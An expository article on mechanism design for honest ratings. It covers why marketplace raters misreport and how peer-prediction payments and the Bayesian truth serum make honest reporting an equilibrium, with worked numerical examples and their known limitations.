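# Eliciting honest ratings with peer prediction and truth serums

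## Why raters misreport, and what a payment for honesty can use

A reputation system collects reports about how a person or firm behaved in past dealings and shows them to whoever is considering dealing with that party. The most familiar ones are in online marketplaces, where buyers rate sellers and guests rate hosts. AI agents that buy or negotiate on someone's behalf can rate each other in the same way. These systems depend on what raters report, and often nobody can check a report because nobody else was there. Peer prediction is a family of methods for this situation. The center, which collects the reports and computes the payments, pays each rater by a formula that compares her report with other raters' reports. The designer picks the formula so that honesty pays her best as long as the others are honest too. The Bayesian truth serum is a closely related method in which each rater also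 forecasts how the others will answer.

A buyer orders a camera lens from a seller with several hundred ratings, nearly all positive. The lens arrives late and scratched. She can report this, leave a positive rating anyway, or report nothing, but none of these will get her a better lens.

### Reasons for a false or missing report

One reason is effort. A report takes a few minutes and benefits only other people, so too few get written, a problem that *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) calls underprovision. *Tit for Tat?* (Holtz and Fradkin, 2020) reports that guests on the home-rental site Airbnb review their hosts 69% of the time. The missing 31% matter because they differ from the rest. *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?* (Fradkin and Holtz, 2022) analyses a trial on guests who had stayed at a listing with no reviews and had not reviewed it after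 eight or nine days. Airbnb sent some of them a reminder and offered others a $25 coupon for a review. The coupon raised the review rate by 53%, and the reviews it brought in gave lower ratings on average.

When Airbnb paid guests to write reviews, the match between guests and listings got worse. Fradkin's essay *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?* attributes this mainly to the paid-for reviews tracking quality less closely than the voluntary ones, even though they were more negative. Airbnb paid $25 for any review, so a guest could earn the money with a careless sentence.

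Kind raters do leave ratings, but their ratings are too generous. Holtz and Fradkin report that ratings on Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work, rose from 2005 until 80.7% of them were between 4.75 and 5 stars in 2014. A low rating can keep a freelancer from getting her next job, and clients feel bad about giving one, so the score that counts as "bad" keeps rising. Private feedback, which does the freelancer no such harm, did not show the same steady rise.

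The lens buyer may also fear a bad rating in return. Until spring 2007, buyers and sellers on eBay rated each other positive, neutral or negative, and eBay posted each rating immediately, so whoever rated second could answer in kind. Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2012), in *Engineering Trust*, studied about 700,000 eBay transactions from seven countries. Roughly 70% of buyers and 70% of sellers left feedback. If they had decided independently, both would have left feedback in 49% of trades, but both did in about 64%. The correlation between the two ratings is better evidence that sellers answered in kind. It was 0.35 when the buyer rated second and 0.88 when the seller did. Trades that went wrong for both sides would raise both correlations, so they cannot easily explain the gap.

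Open retaliation was rare. Trades in which both sides left a bad rating made up less than 1.2% of those where both left any. But the threat was enough to keep buyers quiet. In a sample from eBay's American site, buyers gave a neutral, negative or later withdrawn rating only 1.4% of the time, while the researchers Dellarocas and Wood, whom Bolton and colleagues cite, estimated that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied in about 21% of eBay transactions. (That estimate leans on assumptions about what silence means, so the exact figure deserves little weight. The distance between 1.4 and 21 is harder to wave away.)

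eBay then changed its rules in a way that exposed the fear quite directly. From spring 2007 buyers could add detailed ratings on a five-point scale, and eBay showed sellers only the averages, so a seller could not tell who had given what. Among buyers whose detailed ratings averaged 1, the bottom of the scale, about 15% still gave the seller a positive open rating. They had reason to. When such an unhappy buyer left an open negative, the seller hit back with a negative of his own with probability 0.468. When she hid the low marks behind an open positive, the probability was 0.004.

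Bolton and colleagues tested how rating rules affect a market's efficiency in a laboratory in Cologne, where 192 students traded for 60 rounds in a copy of eBay's auction in which the seller chose the quality after the sale. Under the old open rules, the students realised 47% of the possible gains from trade. Adding the one-sided detailed rating raised that efficiency by 27%. Making both sides rate blind raised it by 16%, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.32). Under blind rating, sellers also rated their buyers in only 34% of trades, down from about 60%.

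Airbnb tested the blind version on real customers in May and June 2014. *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems* (Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz, 2021) analyses the experiment, in which Airbnb published reviews at once for one group and for the other hid them until both parties had written or the time ran out. Hiding reviews raised participation, apparently because people wanted to see what the other side had written about them. Guests' one-star ratings of hosts fell by 31%, which Holtz and Fradkin read as less retaliation, and the rate at which guests wrote something negative rose by 12%. But the effect was small in absolute terms. Among the reviews guests wrote, the share with negative text rose from 13% to 14%, and the share with five stars fell from 74% to 73%. Fradkin and colleagues found no reduction in adverse selection, the problem of bad listings passing for good ones.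 Hiding reviews removes the chance to retaliate, but it does not correct misreporting that comes from laziness or kindness.

Other raters have something to gain from a particular answer. A seller's rival gains from a low rating, as does a referee judging a competitor's paper. A bribed rater gains from a high one, and bribery is well organised. For *The Market for Fake Reviews*, He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2022) sent research assistants into private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruit reviewers. On an average day in 2020 they found about 23 groups, with some 16,000 members and 568 review requests each. The reviewer buys the product and posts a five-star review, and the seller refunds her through PayPal. For about 15% of products, the seller also offers a commission, $6.24 on average. Because the purchase is real, Amazon marks the review as verified.

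He and colleagues followed roughly 1,500 of these products. Average weekly ratings rose from 4.3 to 4.5 stars at the peak and sales from about 16 units a week to 20, and both fell again after the recruiting stopped. The share of one-star reviews then rose by about 70%, and it rose most for the youngest products, as one would expect if the bought ratings had misled customers rather than simply given good new products a start. Amazon eventually deleted 43% of the reviews on these products, against 23% on products for which no recruiting was seen, but the median delay before deletion was 53 days and the median campaign lasted six days.

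Any payment for honesty has to compete with that refund, which covers the full price of the product. Collusion, where raters coordinate their reports, is also a problem for methods that compare raters with each other. A researcher explains in Nautilus' *How Can We Spot Fake Product Reviews?* that sellers who buy reviews get them from a relatively small pool of people. Two reports from that pool will agree perfectly but give the center no information about the product.

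A payment can counter some reasons for misreporting better than others. A modest sum can make up for a few minutes' effort, and perhaps for a little reluctance to be unkind. But retaliation and bribes are incentives to misreport, so they work against the payment. Bolton and colleagues raise this objection to the scheme of Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, which makes honesty an equilibrium when no other incentive distorts the feedback, and which doesn't account for reciprocal ratings. We therefore assume here that the lens buyer faces no threat or bribe and would tell the truth for a small reward. The center still needs something to base that reward on.

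### What one bad experience tells a rater

Miller and colleagues use a small example in which an item is either good or bad, with probability 0.5 each. These probabilities are the prior, meaning those held before anyone has tried the item. Each rater tries it and privately observes a signal, "high" for a good experience or "low" for a bad one. A rater gets a "high" signal with probability 0.85 if the item is good and 0.45 if it is bad.

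Before trying the item, a rater expects "high" with probability 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.65. Suppose she sees "low". A good item produces "low" with probability 0.15 and a bad one with probability 0.55, so its overall probability is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.35. Her posterior, the probability she now assigns to the item being good, is (0.5 × 0.15) / 0.35, or about 0.214.

What matters for the payment is her belief about somebody else. Another buyer of the same item, whose report the center will compare with hers, is the reference rater. After her own "low", she gives the reference rater a "high" with probability

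0.214 × 0.85 + 0.786 × 0.45 ≈ 0.54.

Had she seen "high", her posterior for a good item would have been 0.654, and the same sum would have come to about 0.71. (The 2004 draft prints 0.51 at this step, a slip; its own later arithmetic uses 0.71.)

The example assumes that everyone, including the center, knows the three starting numbers. It also assumes that the item's quality stays fixed and that, once this quality is known, one rater's experience gives no further information about another's. Fixed quality is often a reasonable assumption for a product but, as Miller and colleagues concede, less so for a seller. A seller can serve one customer well and the next one badly, in which case the first buyer's experience may be a poor guide to the second's.

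### Why paying for agreement fails

The obvious scheme is to pay a rater one dollar if their report matches the reference rater's, and nothing otherwise. This seems sensible because honest people who tried the same item should agree more often than not.

A rater who saw "low" and expects the reference rater to be honest earns the dollar with probability 0.46 if she reports "low" and 0.54 if she reports "high", so she does better by lying. A rater who saw "high" also reports "high", because that earns the dollar with probability 0.71, compared with 0.29 for "low". Every rater who expects the others to be honest therefore reports "high", and the center pays for reports that would be the same even if every item were bad.

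A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each participant, such that nobody can gain by changing her own strategy while the others keep theirs. Honest reporting by everyone is not a Nash equilibrium under the matching payment, because the "low" rater expects to gain eight cents by misreporting (54 cents against 46). Everyone saying "high" regardless of what they saw is a Nash equilibrium, because each rater is then certain to get her dollar and would get nothing if she alone said "low".

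Raising the reward increases the incentive to lie. At $100 a match, the lie is worth about eight dollars rather than eight cents. With no payment, the "low" rater was at least indifferent between the two reports and might have told the truth out of habit.

Matching would reward honesty if bad items gave a "high" only 15% of the time, because a rater who saw "low" would put the chance of a peer's "high" at about a quarter. It fails when a rater who had a bad experience still expects others to have had a good one, as a customer of a well-rated seller would. If the prior for "good" is 0.9 instead of 0.5 and the rest of the original example is unchanged, a rater who saw "low" puts the chance of a peer's "high" at 0.73. Future customers most need the lens buyer's report of the scratch, but the better the seller's reputation, the more expected payment she loses by mentioning it.

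### Scoring a forecast

The rater who saw "low" and the rater who saw "high" both think a peer is more likely than not to report "high", so if they were paid for guessing the more likely report, both would give the same answer. But the first rater puts the probability at 0.54 and the second at 0.71. A center that could get raters to reveal these probabilities truthfully could infer their signals.

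Getting people to report probabilities truthfully is an old problem in forecasting, and it has a neat solution. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of rain tomorrow is 0.7, and a naive scheme pays her the probability she gave to whatever happens. If she reports 0.7, her expected payment is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. If she reports 1, her expected payment is 0.70, so the scheme rewards her for exaggerating her confidence.

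A proper scoring rule is a payment for a forecast whose expected value is highest when the forecaster states what she really believes. (The rule is strictly proper if every other statement pays less.) Two of the best known are:

- the logarithmic rule, which pays the natural logarithm of the probability she gave to the outcome that occurred;
- the quadratic rule, which pays twice that probability, minus the sum of the squares of all the probabilities she stated.

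For the forecaster who believes 0.7, the expected payments come out as follows.

| Stated chance of rain | Naive rule | Logarithmic rule | Quadratic rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | −0.693 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.58 | −0.611 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | −0.765 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | 0.70 | minus infinity | 0.40 |

Both proper rules give the highest expected payment at 0.7, and calculus shows that an honest report does best whatever the belief. Let p be the true belief and q the stated one. Under the logarithmic rule, the expected payment is p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q). Its slope is p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero only at q = p. Under the quadratic rule, misstating the belief lowers the expected payment by exactly 2(p − q)², so the loss is small for a slight exaggeration and grows quickly for larger ones. The logarithmic rule is much harsher on extreme reports. A forecaster who calls rain certain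 faces an unlimited loss if it stays dry.

Negative scores are not a problem, because multiplying a proper rule by a positive constant or adding a fixed sum to it doesn't change which report is best for the forecaster. The center can therefore add enough to make the job worth taking, and multiply the scores by enough to make a careful report worth the effort. This assumes that the forecaster cares only about her average payment. If she dislikes risk, she may shade her report toward the middle.

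Weather offices can use such rules because everyone later sees whether it rained, but nobody will ever announce whether the lens seller was good. The only later information that the buyer's experience helps predict is another buyer's report. In *Eliciting Honest Feedback in Electronic Markets*, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2002) therefore proposed paying the buyer according to how well her report predicts the other buyer's.

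## Paying a rater for predicting another rater's report

Miller and colleagues call their scheme the peer-prediction method. The buyer of the scratched lens reports "low" or "high", and the center works out the forecast that her report implies, so she never has to state a probability.

1. Each rater sends the center her report without seeing anyone else's.
2. For each rater, the center picks another buyer of the same item as the reference rater.
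3. The center supposes that the first rater's report is true and uses Bayes' rule to compute how likely the reference rater then is to report "high".
4. The center scores that probability with a proper scoring rule against what the reference rater actually reported, and pays the first rater the score.

In the running example, the mechanism scores a report of "low" as a forecast that the reference rater will report "high" with probability 0.536, and a report of "high" as a forecast that they will do so with probability 0.712. The logarithmic rule then gives four possible scores, one for each pair of reports.

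| Rater's report | Implied chance of a peer's "high" | Score if the peer reports "high" | Score if the peer reports "low" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "low" | 0.536 | −0.624 | −0.767 |
| "high" | 0.712 | −0.340 | −1.243 |

Reporting "high" is the bolder bet, since it scores best if the peer agrees and much worse if the peer doesn't. Reporting "low" scores roughly the same either way. The lens buyer, who saw "low", believes that 0.536 is the right probability. If she is honest, she expects

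0.536 × (−0.624) + 0.464 × (−0.767) ≈ −0.69,

and if she lies, she expects

0.536 × (−0.340) + 0.464 × (−1.243) ≈ −0.76.

(Miller and colleagues report −0.75 because they round intermediate values.) A rater who saw "high" also has a higher expected score from telling the truth (−0.60) than from lying (−0.67).

The lens buyer still thinks the next buyer will probably be satisfied, but that belief no longer gives her a reason to lie. Under the matching payment, reporting "low" was a bet that the peer would also report "low". Here it forecasts a "high" from the peer with less confidence than reporting "high" would, which matches what she believes. The two reports have the same expected score if a rater puts the chance of a peer's "high" at 0.63, and reporting "high" is better only if she puts it above that.

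### Why honesty is an equilibrium

The method depends on stochastic relevance, which means that each value of one rater's signal leads to a different probability distribution for another rater's signal. The example meets this condition because 0.536 and 0.712 differ.

The proof is short. Suppose the reference rater reports honestly, and the first rater has seen signal s. Write g(r | s) for the probability she now gives to the reference rater having seen r. If she reports a, the center scores the forecast g(· | a), so her expected payment is the sum over all r of

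g(r | s) × R(r, g(· | a)),

where R is the scoring rule. Because R is strictly proper, this sum is highest when the forecast is her true belief, g(· | s), and strictly lower for every other forecast. Reporting s gives the center exactly that forecast. By stochastic relevance no other report does, so honesty is her only best reply. The same holds for every rater, which makes honest reporting by everyone a strict Nash equilibrium, meaning that anyone who deviates alone loses by it.

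With the logarithmic rule, the expected loss from reporting a instead of s is the sum over r of g(r | s) ln[g(r | s) / g(r | a)]. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. In the example, the loss is 0.069 after a "low" and 0.065 after a "high". A rater can expect to lose more by lying when one buyer's experience reveals more about the next buyer's.

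The proof assumes that the reference rater is honest, so it doesn't rule out equilibria in which nobody is. Raters often earn more in these equilibria than they do by being honest. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) lists this as one of the method's two main limitations. The other is that the center must know the prior.

### When one signal does not predict another

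Stochastic relevance is a weak condition. Miller and colleagues show that it holds for almost every choice of prior and signal probabilities, and fails only if the numbers happen to cancel exactly. In particular, raters don't have to agree with each other. *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020) gives an example with three signals, in which a rater's own signal leads her to these beliefs about a peer's:

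| Her signal | Peer saw 1 | Peer saw 2 | Peer saw 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

A rater who saw signal 2 expects only one peer in five to have seen it too. She would never report it if the center paid for matches, but she would report it under peer prediction, because the second row differs from the other two.

Without the condition, however, no payment formula can work. Zhang and Chen (2014), in *Elicitability and Knowledge-Free Elicitation with Peer Prediction*, prove this for any mechanism that relies only on the raters' reports. If two signals leave a rater with the same beliefs about everyone else, then any report she might make has the same expected payment after either signal. Whatever is best after one signal is also best after the other, so she can never strictly prefer to tell them apart, even if the center knows the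 prior exactly. (Their version of the condition is slightly weaker, because it considers the other raters' signals jointly. A rater's signal might reveal nothing about either of two peers taken singly but something about whether those two agree, and a center could pay her on that.)

The condition is easy to break by accident. In *Theorist Toolbox*, Koren (2026) had a team of language-model agents design incentives for honest grading at a university. In one of the agents' proposals, two or more graders observe each student's performance in a course, each with some error. The center predicts the student's result from all the *other* grades in the system, meaning the student's grades in other courses and other students' grades in this one, and scores the grader against that prediction.

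The prediction contains no information about how the student did on this occasion, although the scheme looks like peer prediction. A grader has the same belief about the prediction whether she has just read an unusually good exam or an unusually bad one, so her best report is the average she expected before reading anything. In a small test case, always reporting this average scored −1.130, while blending it with what the grader had seen, which the agents had called honest reporting, scored −1.348. An agent acting as reviewer rejected the proposal. Koren warns that the mathematics in the paper is unverified, but this failure follows directly from Zhang and Chen's argument.

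The center could have avoided this problem by scoring each grader on how well her report predicted the other grader's report of the same performance. If the student had a good day, both graders would have seen it.

### Buying a careful report

So far we have assumed that the rater gets her signal without effort. A real rater has to try the item and write down what happened, and she could guess instead. In the running example, a rater who hasn't tried the item gives a peer's "high" a probability of 0.65, just above the break-even point of 0.63. Her best guess is therefore "high", with an expected score of −0.656. A rater who tries the item and reports honestly has an expected score of −0.632, averaged over what she might find, so trying the item raises her expected score by only 0.024 points.

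The center can raise this by multiplying every score by the same number. If a careful trial costs the rater a dollar's worth of effort, the multiplier must be at least about $41.50 a point. A large multiplier can also outweigh a bribe, up to a limit. Miller and colleagues prove that a large enough multiplier exists whenever stochastic relevance holds, because a signal that changes the rater's forecast raises her expected score. They extend the result to raters who choose how thoroughly to test. If each further test adds less to the expected score than the one before, the center can pick a multiplier that leads the rater to run as many tests as the center wants, provided it can estimate the cost of testing.

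At $42 a point, though, every logarithmic score is a fine, and the largest is about $52. To get anyone to take part, the center adds a constant, which doesn't weaken the incentive to make an effort. How much it must add depends on what it promises:

- If raters only need to break even on average, adding $27.55 is enough. The average payment is then about $1, the cost of the effort. But a rater who honestly reports "high" and meets a peer who reports "low" owes the center nearly $25.
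- If no rater may ever owe money, the center has to add about $52. The average payment rises to almost $26, for the same dollar's worth of effort.

Both figures are large because one buyer's experience in this example is weak evidence about the next buyer's. If buyers' experiences were more closely related, a smaller multiplier would be enough.

The $25 loss would upset most raters. Miller and colleagues point out that an honest rater who loses money may blame her honesty rather than her luck, and that hardly anyone will check the proofs. They suggest having outside experts or auditors vouch for the system.

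Large swings in payment also matter because the proof assumes that raters care only about their average payment. Miller and colleagues mention three remedies for raters who dislike risk. If the center knows how much a rater values each sum of money, it can adjust her payments so that their value to her follows the scoring rule. If it doesn't, it can pay her in lottery tickets, so that a higher score gives her a better chance at a fixed prize. A rater who wants the prize then maximises her expected score whatever her attitude to risk, although in experiments this has worked well but not perfectly. The center can also score her against several reference raters and pay her the average of those scores. This removes the risk of being matched with a single odd peer, but she still bears the risk that the item itself is unusually good or bad.

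The variance of payments also depends on the scoring rule. When quality and signals follow normal distributions and the center scales each rule to induce the same effort, the variance is about a quarter higher under the quadratic rule than under the logarithmic one. But the logarithmic rule puts no limit on how much a rater can lose.

The quadratic rule has another advantage when raters must summarize a detailed experience in a few stars. With it, a forecast's expected score always falls as the forecast gets further from the rater's belief, so she prefers the available forecast closest to that belief. Miller and colleagues use this to show that a center can offer any number of grades and make the right grade the best report, if items are either good or bad and better experiences are always stronger evidence of a good item. Their grades divide the probability that the item is good into equal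 steps, which may correspond to very unequal steps in experience. Other divisions may also work. Miller and colleagues leave open whether the same can be done with more than two types of item.

### Balancing the budget

A center that can't afford these payments can have the raters pay one another. With at least three raters, it pays each rater her own score minus that of another rater whose score she can't influence.

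Suppose the center scores Ana's report against Ben's, Ben's against Cleo's, and Cleo's against Ana's. Ana's report affects her own score and Cleo's but not Ben's, so the center subtracts Ben's score from hers. Likewise, it subtracts Cleo's score from Ben's and Ana's from Cleo's. If Ana and Ben report "low" and Cleo reports "high", the payments are as follows.

| Rater | Own score | Score subtracted | Net payment |
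|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | −0.767 | −0.624 (Ben's) | −0.143 |
| Ben | −0.624 | −1.243 (Cleo's) | +0.619 |
| Cleo | −1.243 | −0.767 (Ana's) | −0.476 |

The payments add up to zero, and honesty remains each rater's best reply because the subtracted score doesn't depend on her report.

But if the three raters are equally well informed, each expects a net payment of zero, so the scheme gives her no reason to join, though it makes effort worthwhile once she has. A rater who knows that her own signals are less reliable than the others' expects to lose. Miller and colleagues suggest collecting a deposit in advance, or excluding raters who don't pay what they owe. A deposit stops raters from leaving after a bad result, but raters as a group can earn money only if it comes from outside the group. Collecting from raters is easier for sites that pay in points, since they can deduct points without asking.

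### Scoring raters in sequence

Buyers report at different times, and later buyers would like to read the earlier ratings. The center can publish each report as it arrives and score each rater against the next rater's report. The posterior after each report becomes the prior for the next rater.

If the first rater in the running example reports "low", the probability that the item is good falls from 0.5 to 0.214. The center then treats a "low" from the second rater as a forecast that the third will report "high" with probability 0.48, and a "high" as a forecast of 0.59. These two forecasts are closer together than the first rater's were, so the second rater stands to lose less by lying.

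This gets worse when a long record leaves little doubt about an item. Suppose earlier reports have brought the probability that the item is good to 0.99. A "low" then implies a forecast of 0.836 and a "high" one of 0.848, and a rater who lies after a "low" loses less than 0.001 points, compared with 0.069 at the start. The center would have to multiply its payments by more than a hundred to restore the original incentive. The lens seller, with several hundred good ratings, is in this position. The calculation assumes that quality never changes. If the center allowed for a good seller having recently become careless, one scratched lens would change its forecast more, and the incentive would be stronger.

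The last rater in a finite sequence has no successor, so the center has no report to score hers against, and she has no reason to be careful or even to reply. The rater before her then can't count on being scored against an honest report, and the same problem extends back to the first rater.

The solution is to end the chain with a ring. With ten raters, the center can score the eighth against the ninth, the ninth against the tenth, and the tenth against the eighth. It must keep all three reports secret until the last has arrived, because if the tenth rater could read the eighth's report, she would know the outcome she was supposed to predict and would copy it. The center can also divide all ten raters into rings of three or four and publish each ring's reports once they are all in, which lets later raters learn from earlier ones and balances the budget within each ring.

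### What the center has to know

To turn a rater's report into a forecast of another's, the center needs the prior probability of each type of item and the probability of each signal given that type. The raters must also agree with these probabilities. The 2024 survey *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* calls this the "common-prior-single-signal" case, in which all raters start with the same beliefs and each learns one signal, which the center then asks her to report.

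Miller and colleagues propose estimating the probabilities from past ratings. A site could sort its products into nine types by the percentage of buyers who rated them "high" (about 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%), and use the share of products in each type as the prior. In their example, the first rater of a new product has a 0.50 chance of reporting "high". If that rater reports "high", the chance that the next rater does too rises to 0.59.

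Witkowski and Parkes (2012), in *Peer Prediction without a Common Prior*, object that learning the prior from past ratings is circular. The center has no problem to solve if the past raters were honest without being paid for it, and it learns the wrong prior if they weren't.

In the running example, a wrong prior can give a rater a reason to lie. Suppose half of all items are good and the raters know it, but flattering old ratings have convinced the center that nine in ten are. The center now treats a "low" as a forecast that a peer will report "high" with probability 0.73, and a "high" as a forecast of 0.83, so the break-even point moves up to 0.78. A buyer who had a good experience puts the chance of a peer's "high" at 0.71, which is below the new break-even point, so she does better by reporting "low". The buyer with the scratched lens also reports "low", so the center can't tell the two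 apart.

Raters may also disagree with the center when the center's numbers are right. Suppose the center uses the correct prior of 0.5, but the lens buyer believed before her purchase that the item was good with probability 0.9. After seeing the scratch, she still gives the next buyer a 0.73 chance of reporting "high". This is well above the original break-even point of 0.63, so she reports "high" too. With these signal probabilities, a rater who expects an honest peer will tell the truth as long as her own prior is between about 0.29 and 0.74. So with only two possible reports, the method can work despite considerable disagreement about an item of middling reputation.

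Differences in taste cause a similar problem. If a fan of action films enjoyed a film, a fan of romantic comedies may be less likely to enjoy it, and a center that treats the two as interchangeable will move its forecast in the wrong direction. The center therefore has to estimate each rater's tastes and how raters with those tastes respond to each type of item. Miller and colleagues suggest adapting the software that recommends films from a user's past ratings, so that it predicts the probability of each possible rating instead of a single number.

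A rater may also know something useful that the center never asked about. Miller and colleagues imagine an economist on a mixed review panel who knows some computer science. She judges a proposal as an economist would, but she can also tell how the computer scientists will take it. If the center asks only for her own opinion and scores it against a computer scientist's, she will sometimes shade her report to bring the center's forecast closer to hers. The remedy is to ask for her view of the proposal from each discipline's standpoint. In general, the center has to ask about enough aspects that nothing left over would help to predict the next report. (A rater who doesn't know whose report she will be scored against, or how the center forms its forecast, may not be able to work out which way to lie.)

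The center could also ask raters for their priors. Miller and colleagues show that honesty is still an equilibrium if raters can report their other beliefs along with their signals. They recommend collecting the priors before the rater tries the item, since her experience may change how she remembers her expectations. The center has to collect the signal separately, because it needs that report to score another rater. But a buyer would have to state how likely each type of item is and how often each type satisfies people, which is a lot to ask.

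Witkowski and Parkes need much less from the rater. In the simpler of their two mechanisms, she states the probability that another buyer will have a good experience, both before and after she tries the item. The center infers that her own experience was good if her probability went up and bad if it went down. Raters can hold any priors, and the center needn't know them. But the center must reach the rater before she tries the item, as a travel site can when a customer books, and the mechanism works only when there are two possible signals.

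## The Bayesian truth serum and its version for small groups

In the Bayesian truth serum, each rater reports what she saw after the experience and forecasts what share of the other raters will give each answer. These forecasts replace the prior, so the center no longer needs to know it. Drazen Prelec of MIT published the method in 2004 with surveys in mind. *"Truth serum" mechanisms for survey research* (Prelec, 2019) gives the example of asking people whether they have had more than twenty sexual partners in the past year, where nobody else can check the answer.

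### Rewarding the surprisingly common answer

A rater's score has two parts. The information score depends on her answer. It is the natural logarithm of the answer's actual frequency divided by its predicted frequency, so it is positive when an answer turns out to be more common than the group expected. The prediction score depends on her forecast, and is zero for a perfect forecast and negative for any other. If she gave answer k, her total is

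ln(x_k / ȳ_k) + α × Σ x_m ln(y_m / x_m),

where x_m is the share of raters who gave answer m, y_m is the share she predicted for it, and the sum runs over all possible answers. The predicted frequency ȳ_k is the geometric mean of everybody's predictions for k, which is what averaging their logarithms gives. The weight α can be any positive number, and Prelec's 2019 version sets it to 1.

The majority answer can easily lose under this rule. In a survey that Prelec describes, 67% of respondents said that Philadelphia was the capital of Pennsylvania, but the group had predicted 77%. "No" got 33% against a predicted 23%. The information score was therefore about 0.36 for "no" and −0.14 for "yes". (The capital is Harrisburg.)

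The prediction score is the logarithmic scoring rule applied to the final shares, so an honest forecast is best. An honest answer is also best, because it is a rater's best guess at the answer that the group will underestimate. The lens buyer, who saw "low", treats her own experience as a sample of one and expects 46% of the other buyers to report "low". Buyers who saw "high" expect only 29% to do so. The group's average forecast mixes these two figures, so she expects it to be below 46%. By the same reasoning, she expects the group to overestimate "high". With very many raters, she expects an information score of 0.15 for reporting "low" and −0.19 for reporting "high", although she still thinks that most buyers were satisfied.

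### A coin with one head or two

In a simple example, a coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed. A very large number of raters each see one toss and report what came up.

A rater who sees tails knows the coin is fair and forecasts half heads and half tails. A rater who sees heads gives the two-headed coin a probability of 2/3, so she forecasts 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0.5 = 5/6 heads and 1/6 tails. If everyone is honest, the information scores depend on the coin as follows.

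| | Fair coin | Two-headed coin |
|---|---|---|
| Actual share of heads and tails | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 and 0 |
| Predicted share of heads and tails | 0.645 and 0.289 | 0.833 and 0.167 |
| Information score for "heads" | −0.26 | 0.18 |
| Information score for "tails" | 0.55 | minus infinity |

The rater who saw tails knows that the first column applies. She gets 0.55 for reporting tails and −0.26 for reporting heads, so she tells the truth.

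The rater who saw heads doesn't know which column applies. If she reports heads, she expects a score of 2/3 × 0.18 + 1/3 × (−0.26), or about 0.04. If she reports tails, there is a 2/3 chance that the coin has no tails. The actual share of "tails" is then zero (her own report is a negligible part of a very large sample), and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

A real system can't give a score of minus infinity, so it has to smooth the shares. If the center never counts a share as less than 1%, the lie has an expected score of about −1.7 and the truth still gets 0.03. The floor has to stay below about 12%. Above that, the rater who saw heads does better by reporting tails, because the floor makes an answer nobody else gave look surprisingly common.

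### Why lying costs more than it gains

The argument extends to any number of answers. Write ω for the actual distribution of signals among all raters, p(ω | k) for the probability that a rater with signal k gives to that distribution, and p(s | k) for the probability she gives to a randomly chosen peer having seen s. If everyone else is honest, Bayes' rule turns the information score for answer k into

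ln p(ω | k) − Σ ω_s ln p(s | k) + terms that don't depend on k.

The first term is a logarithmic score for the forecast of the whole distribution that someone with signal k would make. The second term subtracts the corresponding score for forecasting a single peer's answer. A rater who saw a different signal but reports k does worse on both forecasts. She recovers part of her loss on the first term because the second score is subtracted, but not all of it, because the whole distribution carries more information about which signal she saw than one peer's answer does. The rater who saw tails loses 1.10 on the first term by lying and recovers 0.29 on the second.

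Prelec states three theorems about a very large group:

1. Honest answers and honest forecasts form a strict Nash equilibrium. It is the only strict one, apart from those in which everyone relabels the answers in the same way, for example by calling heads "tails" and tails "heads".
2. In the honest equilibrium, a rater's total score is the logarithm of the probability she gave to the actual distribution, plus a constant that is the same for everyone.
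3. Her total score is also the logarithm of the actual share of her signal divided by the share that everyone expected beforehand, plus another common constant.

The second theorem follows from the formula above. When α is 1, an honest rater's prediction score contains the same sum over peers' answers but with a plus sign, so the two sums cancel. The constant makes the whole group's scores add up to zero.

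The coin example illustrates both results. Suppose the coin is fair. Raters who saw tails gave this a probability of 1, and those who saw heads gave it 1/3. The logarithms of these probabilities differ by 1.10, as do the total scores, 0.55 and −0.55. Before the toss, everyone expected 25% tails and 75% heads, so the ratios of actual to expected share are 2 and 2/3, whose logarithms also differ by 1.10. If the actual distribution reveals which of several hypotheses is true, the scores rank raters by how much probability they gave to the true one, so the center can tell which raters to listen to.

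The heads raters lost 0.55 points for honestly reporting an unlucky toss. A rater who has just seen heads expects to lose 0.18 points, averaged over both coins, if she takes part honestly. In *Incentives for Answering Hypothetical Questions*, Jurca and Faltings (2011) object to budget balance because totals can break even only if some people lose, and nobody will pay to answer a poll.

### A seller with five reviews

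The theorems assume a very large group of raters. They also assume a common prior, under which any two raters who give the same answer draw the same inference about everybody else.

A new seller has five honest buyers, and the signal probabilities are those of the running example. Prelec's formula for finite groups compares a rater with every other rater in turn, computes the shares from the remaining three reports, and adds one imaginary vote for each answer so that no share is zero. Averaged over these comparisons, a satisfied buyer's expected information score is −0.10 for reporting "high" and 0.00 for reporting "low", so she does better by reporting "low". A dissatisfied buyer also reports "low", so the center learns nothing from either of them.

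Much of the problem comes from the imaginary votes, which pull each share strongly toward one half when it rests on only three real reports. This makes the rarer answer look more common than the forecasts implied. In this example, honesty becomes the best reply once there are seven raters. The threshold depends on the probabilities, so a center that doesn't know the prior can't calculate it.

Witkowski and Parkes (2014), in *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations*, give a case with three raters in which the failure is larger. An item is good with probability 0.7, and buyers have a good experience with probability 0.8 if it is good and 0.1 if it is bad. A satisfied rater expects a total score of −0.450 if she is honest and 0.298 if she reports "low". In a very large group with the same prior, the information score favours honesty by 0.13 to −0.33. (Witkowski and Parkes print 0.191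 and −0.243, because they insert the average share of good experiences into the formula when they should average the score over good and bad items.)

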